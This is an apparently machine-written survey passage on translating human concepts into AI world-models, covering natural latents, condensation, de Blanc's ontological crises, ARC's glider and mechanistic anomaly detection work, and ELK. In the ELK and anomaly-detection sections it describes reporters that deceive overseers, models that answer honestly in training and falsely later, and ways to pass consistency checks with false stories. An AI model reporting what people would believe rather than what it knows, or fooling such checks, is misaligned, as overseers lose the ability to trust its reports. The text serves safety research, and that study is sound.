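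Carol's coin gives a less extreme version if we replace heads with green and make the first batch 1,000 emeralds examined before T and the second 1,000 examined afterwards. Someone who considers every number of green stones equally likely has the same probabilities as Carol. For this person, the proportion of green stones is approximately natural, and "mostly green" is redundant to within 0.058 bits. Someone who considers every number of *grue* stones equally likely gets the same result for "mostly grue". After a green first batch, these two people expect opposite colours in the second, like the two counters in Neth's example, though each has a very good natural latent under their own probabilities. The theorem doesn't connect the two latents, because the two people disagree about the probabilities of the observables.

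The theorem applies to agents that make the same predictions but have different concepts. It doesn't cover Goodman's riddle, which is about agents that have the same data but make different predictions.

The same gap affects the network that learned from photos of cats and dogs with a red corner pixel. Suppose either half of a training photo is enough to identify the animal, and the halves have nothing else in common. Then "cat or dog" is a natural latent over the two halves. The reversed rule gives the same answers on those photos, so it is an equally good natural latent there. The theorem doesn't cover photos with a yellow pixel.

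A related puzzle doesn't involve dates. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) begins with a red marker and a red car. Redness is plausibly a natural latent over the parts of the marker, and also over the parts of the car, but what makes these the same redness? The post motivates its theorem with this question but doesn't explain how the theorem would answer it. In the emerald case, someone who uses "green" and someone who uses "grue" can agree that all patches of a stone share one colour, whether the stone was examined before T or later. They disagree only about which of the later stones belong with the earlier green ones.

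### The agreed split, near agreement and existence

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts. Erik and colleagues show how much this matters with an example of two particles that are always on the same side of zero. Either particle's position reveals the side, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe such a system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. This description is also complete, but the distance doesn't reveal the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

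The same thing happens with the emeralds that always share a colour. We could describe a pair by the colour of the first stone and whether the second matches it. The second always matches, so the two parts of this description share no information, and the only natural latent over them is an empty one. Colour is no longer natural under this description, even though the world and the predictions are the same.

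Wentworth replies that the universe comes with a strongly preferred way to divide it into regions of space and time that mostly affect their neighbours. How we describe each region separately makes no difference, as with the renamed colours, and only descriptions that mix distant regions cause problems. This is a good reason to describe two stones separately rather than describe one stone and how the other compares with it. Erik remained sceptical, because the centre of mass is a reasonable variable that combines many separate particles.

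The agents' predictions also have to agree exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample to the idea that approximate agreement is enough. A channel carries a message of a million random bits. It outputs the message unchanged if it works and unrelated noise if it is broken. One agent assigns a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel working, and the other assigns the same probability to its being broken.

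For the first agent, the input and output share almost no information, so the empty latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit. For the second agent, the whole message is a natural latent, with a similarly small error. Their latents therefore differ by a million bits. Yet by the usual measure of distance between probability distributions, the agents are only about 50 bits apart, which is the amount of evidence needed to move one to the other's view. The green and grue speakers who favoured their own hypotheses by 1,024 to 1 are even closer, at about 10 bits.

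A commenter under the post doubts that this is a flaw. It seems right that a little evidence can sometimes change which concepts are natural. For example, a short scientific paper can decide between two theories of how the brain works, and its readers may then divide up the whole subject differently. The post also describes other latents for the same two agents that work better. The agents still disagree about how likely each value of these latents is, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. A later addition proves a general bound of this sort, which gets worse as the number of parts grows.

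Finally, a useful natural latent may not exist. An exact one requires some function of X₁ to always equal some function of X₂. If every combination of values is possible, only constant functions meet this requirement, so no exact natural latent can be informative. In Neth's small example, which has only two emeralds, colour isn't yet a natural latent even for the person who counted green stones. That person gave all four colour sequences some probability, with a 2/3 chance that the colours match. If we take the first stone's colour as the latent, the second stone leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about it, out of a possible 1. A constant latent does better, because it fails to account for only the 0.08 bits of information that the two stones share.

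Some ordinary concepts fail to translate because they describe relations. We can't tell whether two stones match by examining only one of them. Similarly, a person's safety often depends on the relation between the person and their surroundings.

Erik and colleagues also complained in 2023 that Wentworth's theorems described infinite limits, while useful abstractions are finite. The speed of a turning gear, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem largely answers this complaint, since it covers two ordinary parts of the world and gives an explicit error. It doesn't answer another, that the theorems don't show that minds or networks learn such variables. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that they would. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, which should suit a system that can pass on only a limited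 amount of information. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, which should suit a system that can't rely on any single input. Experiments are needed to test whether trained networks follow this pressure.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the parts, but most of our concepts apply to some things and not others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with many concepts at once. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, explains it with an imaginary information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim is to minimize the total text fetched. A notebook with several tags should contain what those questions have in common. For instance, notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics can both rely on a third about differential equations.

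Suppose the questions are "What is the first emerald like?" and "What is the second like?" The stones always share a colour, which takes one bit to record, and each has its own size, large or small, which takes another bit. There are several ways to organise the notebooks:

| Notebooks | Cost of one question | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| A complete notebook for each stone | 2 bits | 4 bits |
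| One for the shared colour, one for each size | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| **Lowest possible cost** | **2 bits** | **3 bits** |

A compression program would be satisfied with the first arrangement, since it stores everything in three bits. Only the last one achieves the lowest cost for every set of questions, which Eisenstat calls a perfect condensation. In symbols, the cost of a set A of questions is

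cost(A) = Σ H(notebook | notebooks with all its tags and more) ≥ H(answers to A)

where the sum runs over the notebooks that the clerk fetches. The conditional entropies appear because a specialised notebook can rely on the more general ones that always come with it.

Eisenstat proves that perfect condensations of the same variables have corresponding concepts. The contents of a notebook and all the more general notebooks above it are a function of the matching notebooks in any other perfect condensation. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. It also gives an example with 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. The useful variables are the cluster centres, the group centres, and a shape that all the clusters share. These variables work well because even a single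 point locates its cluster fairly accurately.

The correspondence gets looser when the condensation isn't perfect. *Research directions in condensation* (2026), a list of open problems, considers a random walk, in which a position moves up or down one step at a time. One agent might summarise the walk by its position halfway through, then at the quarter points, and so on. Another might use its positions at different points. The two sets of variables don't match one to one, but a few variables from one set are enough to estimate any variable in the other. The paper also considers a picture of a tree, where one variable gives the tree's rough shape and others describe its branches. Someone who sees only a branch learns something about the whole tree, so the two levels are hard to separate. According to the paper, the strongest version of the theory probably won't apply to many visual scenes.

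*Elementary condensation* (2026) paraphrases the theory as saying that there is a right answer to which concepts are in some data. In the grue problem, that answer depends on the data. If the two emeralds always had different colours, the shared notebook would record whether both were grue or both bleen, and the values in the table would be the same. The theory also starts from a list of variables, and the review recommends thinking of them as questions that interest us, because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame.

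### Identifiability in neural networks

Machine learning researchers approach the problem through identifiability. A representation is identifiable if any two models of a given kind that make the same predictions must have the same representation, apart from harmless differences such as a change of scale.

For language models, part of this is simple algebra. A typical model turns a text x into a list of m numbers, f(x), and has a list g(y) for every possible next word y. The score of the word is f(x) · g(y), and the scores determine the probabilities. Suppose that a second model, with lists f′ and g′ of the same length, gives exactly the same probabilities. The difference in score between a word y and a fixed word y₀ must then be the same in both:

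f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀))

With m suitable words, we can collect these equations into L f(x) = L′ f′(x), where L and L′ are square matrices. If the words are diverse enough for L to have an inverse, we get

f(x) = L⁻¹L′ f′(x)

so a single matrix translates one model's representation into the other's for every text on which they agree. If a linear probe can read a concept from the first model, another linear probe can read it from the second.

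*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) relates the representation to the concepts behind the text. It assumes that latent concepts z₁, …, z_ℓ generate both the text and the next word, that the possible next words are diverse enough, and that the text leaves almost no doubt about the concepts. Under these conditions,

f(x) ≈ A · [log P(z₁ | x), …, log P(z_ℓ | x)] + b

where A is a matrix and b a fixed list of numbers. The representation is then a linear mixture of the model's confidence in each concept. Someone still has to undo the mixing, since A is unknown. The condition about doubt resembles redundancy in that we must be able to recover the concepts from what is visible.

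As with natural latents, near agreement isn't enough, because two models can make almost the same predictions and still have very different internal representations. For example, one number in a model's final representation f(x) might be 1,000 for texts about falconry and 0 for all others, and its only effect might be to raise the probability of one very rare word from one in a million to two in a million. If a second model is identical except that this number is always 0, the two models' predictions differ by less than a millionth of a bit per word. But falconry determines which texts are far apart in the first model's representation, while the second model's final representation may not distinguish falconry at all.

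More varied data can make concepts identifiable in less restricted models. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove that hidden concepts are identifiable if the classes in the data are diverse enough, without assuming a particular type of concept or formula connecting concepts to data. When the diversity condition doesn't hold everywhere, comparing some of the classes can still identify some of the concepts. Designers can therefore aim for diverse classes when they collect data, but varied examples may be hardest to find for the concepts they worry about most.

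*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats identifiability and extrapolation as separate questions. Identifiability concerns how observed variation determines the latent structure, and extrapolation concerns how that structure determines what happens for unobserved attributes. The yellow pixel is an extrapolation problem.

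## Finding a human concept inside an AI's model of the world

The translation theorems compare two agents that make the same predictions. Designers who give a system a goal face a harder problem, because they state the goal in their own categories while the system has to apply it to a model of the world that they may not be able to read and that may change as the system learns.

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website started by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, reduces the problem to writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, so nobody has to argue about human values. The program can use unlimited computing power and never meets another agent like itself. Two difficulties remain. We may not know what diamond is ultimately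 made of, because physicists may yet find something beneath quarks. Even if we know exactly what diamond is, we may not know how to find it in the program's model of the world.

### The diamond maximizer

Arbital starts with a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter based on Solomonoff's prior. The agent considers every program, up to some limit on length and running time, that predicts what its sensors and reward channel will report after each action. It then chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward. To make it maximise diamond instead, we would have to read the amount of diamond off each program. No general rule for this exists, because the programs can represent the world in any format. One might even simulate a universe with a superintelligent civilisation that works out the predictions. We know the meaning only of the output, such as the predicted images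 from a webcam. If we ask for images of diamonds, the agent can get them by taking control of the webcam.

So we might fix the format by requiring every hypothesis to be a simulated universe of classical atoms, in which carbon atoms are objects of type 6. The program can then count the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6. This works until the agent sees evidence of nuclear or quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis that still fits is then a universe containing a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. Because the agent's goal in effect covers only carbon atoms that have no parts, it will try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do in ours.

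Defining the goal in terms of today's physics would avoid that particular mistake, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century. We would like an agent that learns about nuclei, decides that carbon atoms are the ones with six protons, and goes on making diamonds. Arbital calls this the utility rebinding problem and offers no formula for it. Any formula would also have to cover cases that the old goal left open. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether chimpanzees are people, which we have to ask once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them.

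The agent could ask its programmers, but only if it can still identify them. If its goal describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms, adopting a new theory of physics makes them as hard to identify as diamonds.

A more promising approach is to restrict the hypotheses to a language whose categories people can search, such as networks of causes and effects. The agent could then look for diamond by its structure, as something bonded to four similar things, or as the cause of pictures labelled "diamond". But the language must still be able to express any pattern the agent might meet, so the best model in it could be a causal network that merely simulates another program that people can't read. An advanced agent might also conclude that it is probably in a simulation, in which case whoever runs the simulation controls what counts as the cause of the pictures.

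The problem would probably arise long before an AI discovered any new physics. A realistic agent would use several levels of description, thinking about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds and change its categories accordingly.

A commenter on the article objects that the diamond example encourages people to write a goal directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees is a dead end. An agent that learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. This is a fair criticism of the designs based on AIXI. But the agent learns the word from familiar cases, and more than one way of extending it will fit them, so there is still a problem of how the agent generalises.

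### Translating a goal into a new model

An agent whose new model has no place for the terms of its goal faces what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. He proposes a way out for agents whose models have a finite list of hidden states. The goal gives each state of the old model a utility, U₀. A map φ then gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old one. The utility of a new state is the average over the old states it might correspond to:

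U₁(new) = Σ φ(old | new) × U₀(old)

To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones. Together, the maps should let us use each model to approximate the other's predictions. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. Corresponding states should also lead to similar observations. De Blanc measures the mismatches by KL divergence and searches for the maps that make the total small.

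In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The second column below shows the best map from ten runs of the search. The third shows the translated utility for de Blanc's goal, and the last uses the same map to show the translated utility for a different goal, standing on the old third square.

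| New square | Corresponding old square | Goal: right end | Goal: old third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would want. With the other goal, it now prefers the fourth square. That is correct if the designers meant "one step from the right end" and wrong if they meant "two steps from the left end". In a corridor of four squares, both phrases describe the same place, so the original goal is consistent with either. The map produces the first reading because it is based on how the squares behave.

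De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. The method also can't distinguish states that behave alike. Suppose both models have one state in which a painting is genuine and another in which it is a perfect forgery, and no action ever reveals the difference. A map that swaps the two states scores just as well as one that matches each state to its counterpart, though a collector would care which map the agent used.

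### Categories that line up and categories that don't

How hard the translation is depends on what has changed in the model. Pärnpuu (2016) argues in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that the term "ontology identification" covers several problems. The easiest arises when the new model describes the same things in finer detail, as when an agent that knew about water molecules learns that each one consists of two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom. A bridge law, which links a term in one theory to a term in the other, is then enough to translate the goal. For the diamond maximizer, such a law would be "A carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons."

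Sometimes one category corresponds to many arrangements at the finer level. Several combinations of genes produce blue eyes, and a person and a chimpanzee can both be in pain although their brains differ. No single bridge law covers all the cases, so the agent has to recognise what they have in common. More observation may be enough to do this for eye colour, which is visible, but behaviour is a less reliable guide to pain.

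In the hardest cases, the old categories have no counterparts among the new ones. Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that Newton's and Einstein's theories both explain the motion of the planets, but with concepts that have no logical relation to each other. Both use the word "mass", for example, but its meaning differs between them. More data doesn't produce a translation, because both theories can account for much of the same data. Pärnpuu concludes that the agent would need some understanding of the theories themselves.

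This may overstate the break. At everyday speeds the two theories make almost the same predictions, so a map like de Blanc's could probably translate a goal about mass in nearly every situation people deal with, and would become unreliable only near the speed of light. The same may be true of diamond. As de Blanc points out, atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, but this has not changed which stones jewellers sell as diamonds. Many goals would then have a clear translation in ordinary cases and a doubtful one in extreme cases, which is where a powerful optimiser might end up.

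### Gliders

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has looked for a way to identify a concept without first saying what it is made of. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates the idea in the Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change at every timestep by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears one cell to the right and one down after four timesteps.

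Suppose scientists who know none of this have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor detects whether its own cell is alive.

1. *The scientists notice a correlation.* Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of timesteps. In fact this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B, and they call it a glider.
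2. *They train a model to generate realistic sensor readings.* Suppose that the model does this by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and running the rules for 1,000 steps.
3. *They look for the reason the model produces so many A–B patterns.* An argument that treats all the cells as independent predicts only the chance rate. A better argument adds a particular series of events. With a probability of about 0.004% per cell, the starting grid contains the five cells of a glider. If nothing is in its way, a glider on the right diagonal crosses A and reaches B 100 steps later. This raises the estimate to about 0.004%, which is forty times the chance rate but still too low, partly because gliders can also form later.
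4. *They test a new A–B pattern.* They check whether the events in the explanation took place, meaning that the five cells appeared and nothing got in the way. If two separate gliders happened to hit the two sensors at the right moments, the explanation doesn't cover the case, and it doesn't count as a glider.

The definition of a glider therefore comes from the correlation and the model. As with the mediation condition for natural latents, the scientists are looking for whatever makes two observations depend on each other. In this example, they could read the explanation and learn that a glider is five cells. ARC wants a computer to do the last two steps, because people may not be able to understand an explanation of a model with trillions of parameters.

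A realistic explanation would combine several reasons. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation, and the remaining 0.01% comes from acorns, small patterns that expand and might set off both sensors. Nobody has labelled these parts of the explanation. The scientists set a threshold, say 99.9%, and treat a new case as suspect if any argument explains at least that much of the correlation in the training data but doesn't cover the new case. An argument that leaves out acorns still explains 99.99%, so the method flags every case where an acorn sets off both sensors.

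### The normal reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* states the general form. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is ARC's name for the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) A model predicts camera footage of a diamond in a vault, and in every training case the diamond really stays there. The image normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames, the image still doesn't change, but the normal reason no longer applies.

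Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for cases where the model reaches its output in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. It can therefore flag an ordinary-looking input and accept a strange one. ARC hoped that it would also catch a model that gives honest answers in training and deliberately false ones later, since different mechanisms would produce the honest and false answers.

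In the simplest case, the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, and reason k accounts for a share p_k of the training cases. Some reasons may be bad, such as tampering with the cameras. The designers don't know which ones are bad, but they believe the bad ones have a combined share of at most ε. Any set of reasons with a total share of at least 1 − ε could therefore be the complete set of good ones. The method trusts a new case only if every such set includes the reason the diamond appears safe in that case.

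This method catches any bad reason if the designers are right about ε. It also flags every good reason whose share is ε or less. If a thousand equally common good reasons explain the steady image and ε is 0.1%, the method can leave out any one of them, so it flags every case. ARC considers this manageable because careful preparation of the training data can make ε very small. But the method cannot distinguish a rare good reason from a rare bad one.

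### Unusual gliders and arbitrary conditions

A glider gun is a pattern that keeps emitting gliders. Anyone who understands gliders would call these real. But the explanation learned from the training data includes gliders forming at random in the starting grid, so the method flags a gun's gliders as abnormal. Likewise, if nobody tried to steal the diamond from the vault during training, a clever new defence against a robber looks as abnormal as tampering with the cameras. Including examples of guns in the training data would fix this, but such examples might occur only in worlds with AI systems that can also fool the people labelling the data.

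ARC's proposed remedy uses both sensors to locate the glider as their latest common cause. An explanation now has to account for the correlation in training and, separately, for why A fired and why B fired in the new case. If every explanation that does this also has to account for the link between A and B, the case counts as a glider. In the vault, the two sensors could be a camera and a pressure plate. If there is no robbery, or the defence succeeds, both readings depend on the diamond being safe, whereas a robber who tampers with the sensors affects the readings in some other way. ARC wasn't sure that this would work.

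It also gives its expected verdicts for a range of cases. For strawberries, the correlation is between the usual shape, colour, seeds and flavour.

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One glider hits A and another hits B | not a glider |
| A glider hits debris, starts to fall apart, and recovers after hitting more debris | probably not a glider |
| A glider comes from a gun | a glider, if the remedy works |
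| A laboratory makes an imitation strawberry | not a strawberry |
| A machine copies a strawberry atom by atom | not a strawberry |
| Someone grows a strawberry from a synthesised copy of its genome | not a strawberry |
| A robot picks a strawberry in a field | a strawberry, if the remedy works |

Many people would eat the berry grown from a synthesised genome and call it a strawberry. ARC came to think that rejecting copies is right, and compares it to asking an AI to move you somewhere without letting it kill you and create a perfect copy at the destination. Still, the method finds a narrower category than the ordinary one. That may suit designers who mainly want to avoid fakes, but it is less suitable for a system meant to do new things.

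The other main problem comes from arbitrary conditions. Choose some event X that happens in the new case but was rare in training, such as "cell 33004 is on and cell 40092 is off". We can split the explanation in two:

- X doesn't happen, and a glider travels from A to B.
- X happens, and a glider travels from A to B.

If X occurs in only 0.01% of the training cases, the version without X still explains about 99.99% of what gliders explain, but it doesn't cover the new case. We can find such an X for practically any new case, so the method flags nearly all of them.

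This is Goodman's riddle again. "Glider, provided that X doesn't happen" fits the training data about as well as "glider" but differs on the case we care about. If X is "someone first examines it after t", it has the same form as grue. ARC hopes to use the structure of the argument rather than ask for the simplest explanation, since simplicity depends on the language. The steps that carry a glider from A to B involve only the cells near its path, so they don't use the assumption that X doesn't happen. The argument might therefore still apply when X does happen.

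This is a better reply to grue than counting symbols, because the model's own computation determines whether an assumption matters, whatever the cells are called. But it helps only when the model has no grue-like rule. If a network checked cell 33004 before predicting where a glider would go, that check would be part of the mechanism, and the method would correctly treat the two situations as different.

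### Later work on the method

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, tested the approach on language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). They trained detectors on a model's internal features to flag test cases that differ substantially from the training environment. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. The researchers think the techniques may already be useful in low-stakes settings, but not yet in high-stakes ones.

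ARC itself has largely moved on. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher who speaks only for himself calls mechanistic anomaly detection an optional part of the plan and says it is "mostly on the back burner". He says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he couldn't begin to explain how it would work. ARC now concentrates on estimating a network's average behaviour from its parameters, without assuming that unseen outputs resemble observed ones. For a simple type of network with random parameters, it has an algorithm that does this more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. The aim is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test.

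David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, became sceptical of the whole agenda and gives his reasons in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A researcher at ARC replied that the best case for the work rests on a more modest goal, a formal theory of such explanations that applies convincingly to neural networks. Without such a theory, the glider example remains an illustration, and its explanation was easy to find because ARC had specified how the model worked.

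### Whether a narrow dataset could be enough

A forum write-up responding to ARC's request for comments on its work argued that no automatic method could identify a human concept from a limited set of easy examples, because the existence of such a method would have implausible consequences.

1. A question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" has a true answer in every case under consideration.
2. People can label a narrow set of easy cases without error.
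3. The method is safe: it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may answer "no" too often.
4. The method generalises: while unlabelled cases remain, we can train a predictive model in which it finds at least one new "yes".
5. By premise 3, the new answers are correct, so we can add them to the labelled cases and repeat. The process can stop only when it answers every case correctly.
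6. Some of those cases are so unfamiliar that the right answer depends on what people value.
7. The original labels concerned plain matters of fact and contained no information about values.
8. So the method would have produced knowledge of our values from nowhere.

In a reply to a comment, one of the writers illustrated premise 6 with robotic surgery that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs all look healthy, but it starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. Turning a diamond into its mirror image does no harm. A method seems to need information about what we want from dogs and from diamonds to treat the two changes differently. The writers admit that they have no formal proof of impossibility.

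Several commenters rejected step 5 because adding new cases forever doesn't mean reaching all of them. Suppose the task is to recognise Hungarian essays about astrology, and the easy cases are simple essays of up to 100,000 characters. A program could handle a longer essay that ends in a blank space by deleting the space and trying again. Each round would increase the maximum length it can handle by one character, but it would never be able to classify a longer essay without blanks at the end. The writers accepted that they would need a stronger premise, perhaps that each round solves a fixed share of the remaining cases.

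Premise 4 is also a very strong assumption. If we can always find a model that leads to another correct answer, the labels and the training must already contain the information needed for every case, and repetition only extracts it. Premise 3 is unrealistic too, because no finite amount of evidence makes an answer certain. If each of 100 rounds independently has a 99% chance of adding only correct answers, the chance that all of them do is about 37%. One suggestion is to combine several models trained on different sensors, but such models can share the same mistakes.

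Another reply concerns premise 1. In borderline cases, there may be no fact about whether a concept applies. If someone takes a diamond apart atom by atom and reassembles it, the question of whether it stayed in the vault may have no true answer. A method could answer "ambiguous" in such cases, and a system that plans ahead could choose actions that clearly keep the diamond safe. If we exclude these cases from the start, it is much less surprising that a method could answer all the others.

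The writers responded that a method has to identify where the clear cases end, and that this again depends on our values. A mirror-image diamond is a clear case, unlike a mirror-image dog. One commenter thought more might be learned from the labels than the writers allowed. If every pilot in the examples is either both licensed and experienced or neither, a system could detect this and give no verdict on an experienced pilot without a licence. But the unlicensed pilots might also all be called John, Sarah or Kelly, and the system needs an inductive bias to ignore that coincidence.

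Mechanistic anomaly detection could decide where to stop without information about anyone's values, since it stops whenever the normal reason no longer applies. It would presumably reject the mirror-image dog, but also the mirror-image diamond and the glider from a gun. To accept the harmless changes and still reject the dog, it would need information about which differences matter to people, which the easy cases might not supply.

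## Training a model to report what it knows

If people can't find "diamond" in a system's model of the world, they could instead train the system to answer questions about diamonds. But the training answers have to come from people, who can answer reliably only in cases they understand. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to get a model to report facts that people can't observe.

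### Two reporters with the same training score

In the full version of ARC's vault example, an AI system guards the diamond by operating machinery. Its main part is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people and carries them out. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a robber, while another might let the robber take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage could be the same in both cases. But the predictor presumably represents the difference, since predicting the footage required computing what would happen to the camera.

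The designers add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would answer all of these training questions correctly. One is the direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents as true. Another is the human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

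| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | yes | yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | no | no |
| A robber leaves an obvious fake | no | no |
| A robber leaves a fake that no viewer could detect | no | yes |

Only the first three cases can appear in the training data with reliable labels, so the human simulator is a grue-like alternative to the direct translator.

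Christiano and colleagues make this concrete by supposing that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing how they depend on each other. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The person has one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and looks up which of the person's values for location covers that point. The human simulator copies only the footage and the actions into the person's network and fills in everything else as the person would.

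Unlike "grue," the human simulator doesn't look artificial to most people. People produced the labels by watching footage, so simulating them is the most literal way to reproduce the labels. If they mislabel a case predictably, the human simulator copies the mistake and gets a better training score than the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works in the worst case. One researcher proposes a method, and another tries to describe a possible situation in which it produces a bad reporter. The situation can be unlikely, but the question must be straightforward, the reporter's answer must be clearly wrong, and the model must know better. The researchers have no formal definition of "know" and rely on signs such as the model needing the fact to make its predictions.

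### Better labels

One photo with a yellow pixel would show whether a network had learned x or x ⊕ y. To run the same test on the vault, designers need correctly labeled examples of deceptions that people watching the footage would miss.

A person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the case truthfully. Suppose people can think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who checks only a few of the others concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies this observer gets the case wrong. A reporter that simulates someone patient enough to check all hundred gets it right, but it would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

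AI assistants could teach people such facts so that they can label harder cases. Training on their labels again favours a model that simulates the better-informed people. The approach also fails if gradient descent, the usual training procedure, acquires knowledge with less computation than anything resembling science. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why. The predictor would then know things that people couldn't learn from their assistants with a comparable amount of computation.

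Designers could instead search directly for the model of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and have people adopt it. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who used it could predict the footage very well and still not know whether the diamond was in the vault. They would have to find the diamond in an unfamiliar model, which is the original problem.

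### Penalising the human simulator

If the two reporters have the same error on the labelled questions, the designers can add a penalty to the training loss for some feature of how a reporter works. Training should then favour the reporter with the lower penalty.

Preferring the shorter description can select either the direct translator or the human simulator, depending on how the predictor represents the world. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to the human ones. The length of that dictionary depends on the predictor. Counting the people in a room is easy if the predictor represents solid bodies, harder if it represents molecules, and harder still if it represents quantum fields. If a model of human reasoning takes 10 million bits, this preference selects the direct translator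 when the dictionary takes 1 million bits, but it selects the human simulator, which is the grue-like rule, when the dictionary takes 100 million.

*Computation time.* To answer a question, the human simulator has to reason through the footage as a person would, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. In a large predictor, though, looking things up could still take a lot of computation. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables, the answer to a simple question may depend on a great many of them, while the computation needed to simulate a person stays the same if the training cases require only fairly easy human reasoning. A penalty on computation time would work if those cases required hard reasoning that the predictor had already done. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether designers could build such a dataset.

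Designers could penalise reporters for using later parts of the predictor's calculation. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor works out last, whereas the direct translator can stop once the predictor has established that the robber takes the diamond. This penalty can fail if a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and only then decides whether to steal it. The robber has then settled what people will believe before settling whether the diamond is safe. When asked whether the diamond is safe, a reporter can finish early by saying "yes" as soon as it finds *either* that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, and its answer is wrong if the robber goes ahead.

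People could test a reporter for consistency by comparing its answers across cases. Suppose a fake screen tears in one of two nearly identical robberies and stays intact in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only when the screen tears is probably simulating a human. The counterexample is a reporter that works out which checks people can apply and gives answers that pass them. Christiano and colleagues expect that a consistent false story usually exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They are less sure that finding one always takes less computation than translating directly.

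None of these counterexamples involves a trained network. They show that a penalty can fail if the predictor is complicated enough in the right way. Nobody has measured how long the dictionary for a real model would be. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution was possible at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### What the prize entries added

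In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new methods. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 main prizes, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. Main prizes went to proposals that survived all the counterexamples ARC had already listed, and ARC then found new ones for them. These are some of the main families of proposals:

| Proposal | How a bad reporter could pass |
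|---|---|
| Reward answers that change when the predictor's internal state changes | Use the internal state as a source of random numbers, and pick any story that fits the footage |
| Penalise reporters that are easy to convert into predictors of human behaviour | Scramble the human simulator so that nobody can convert it |
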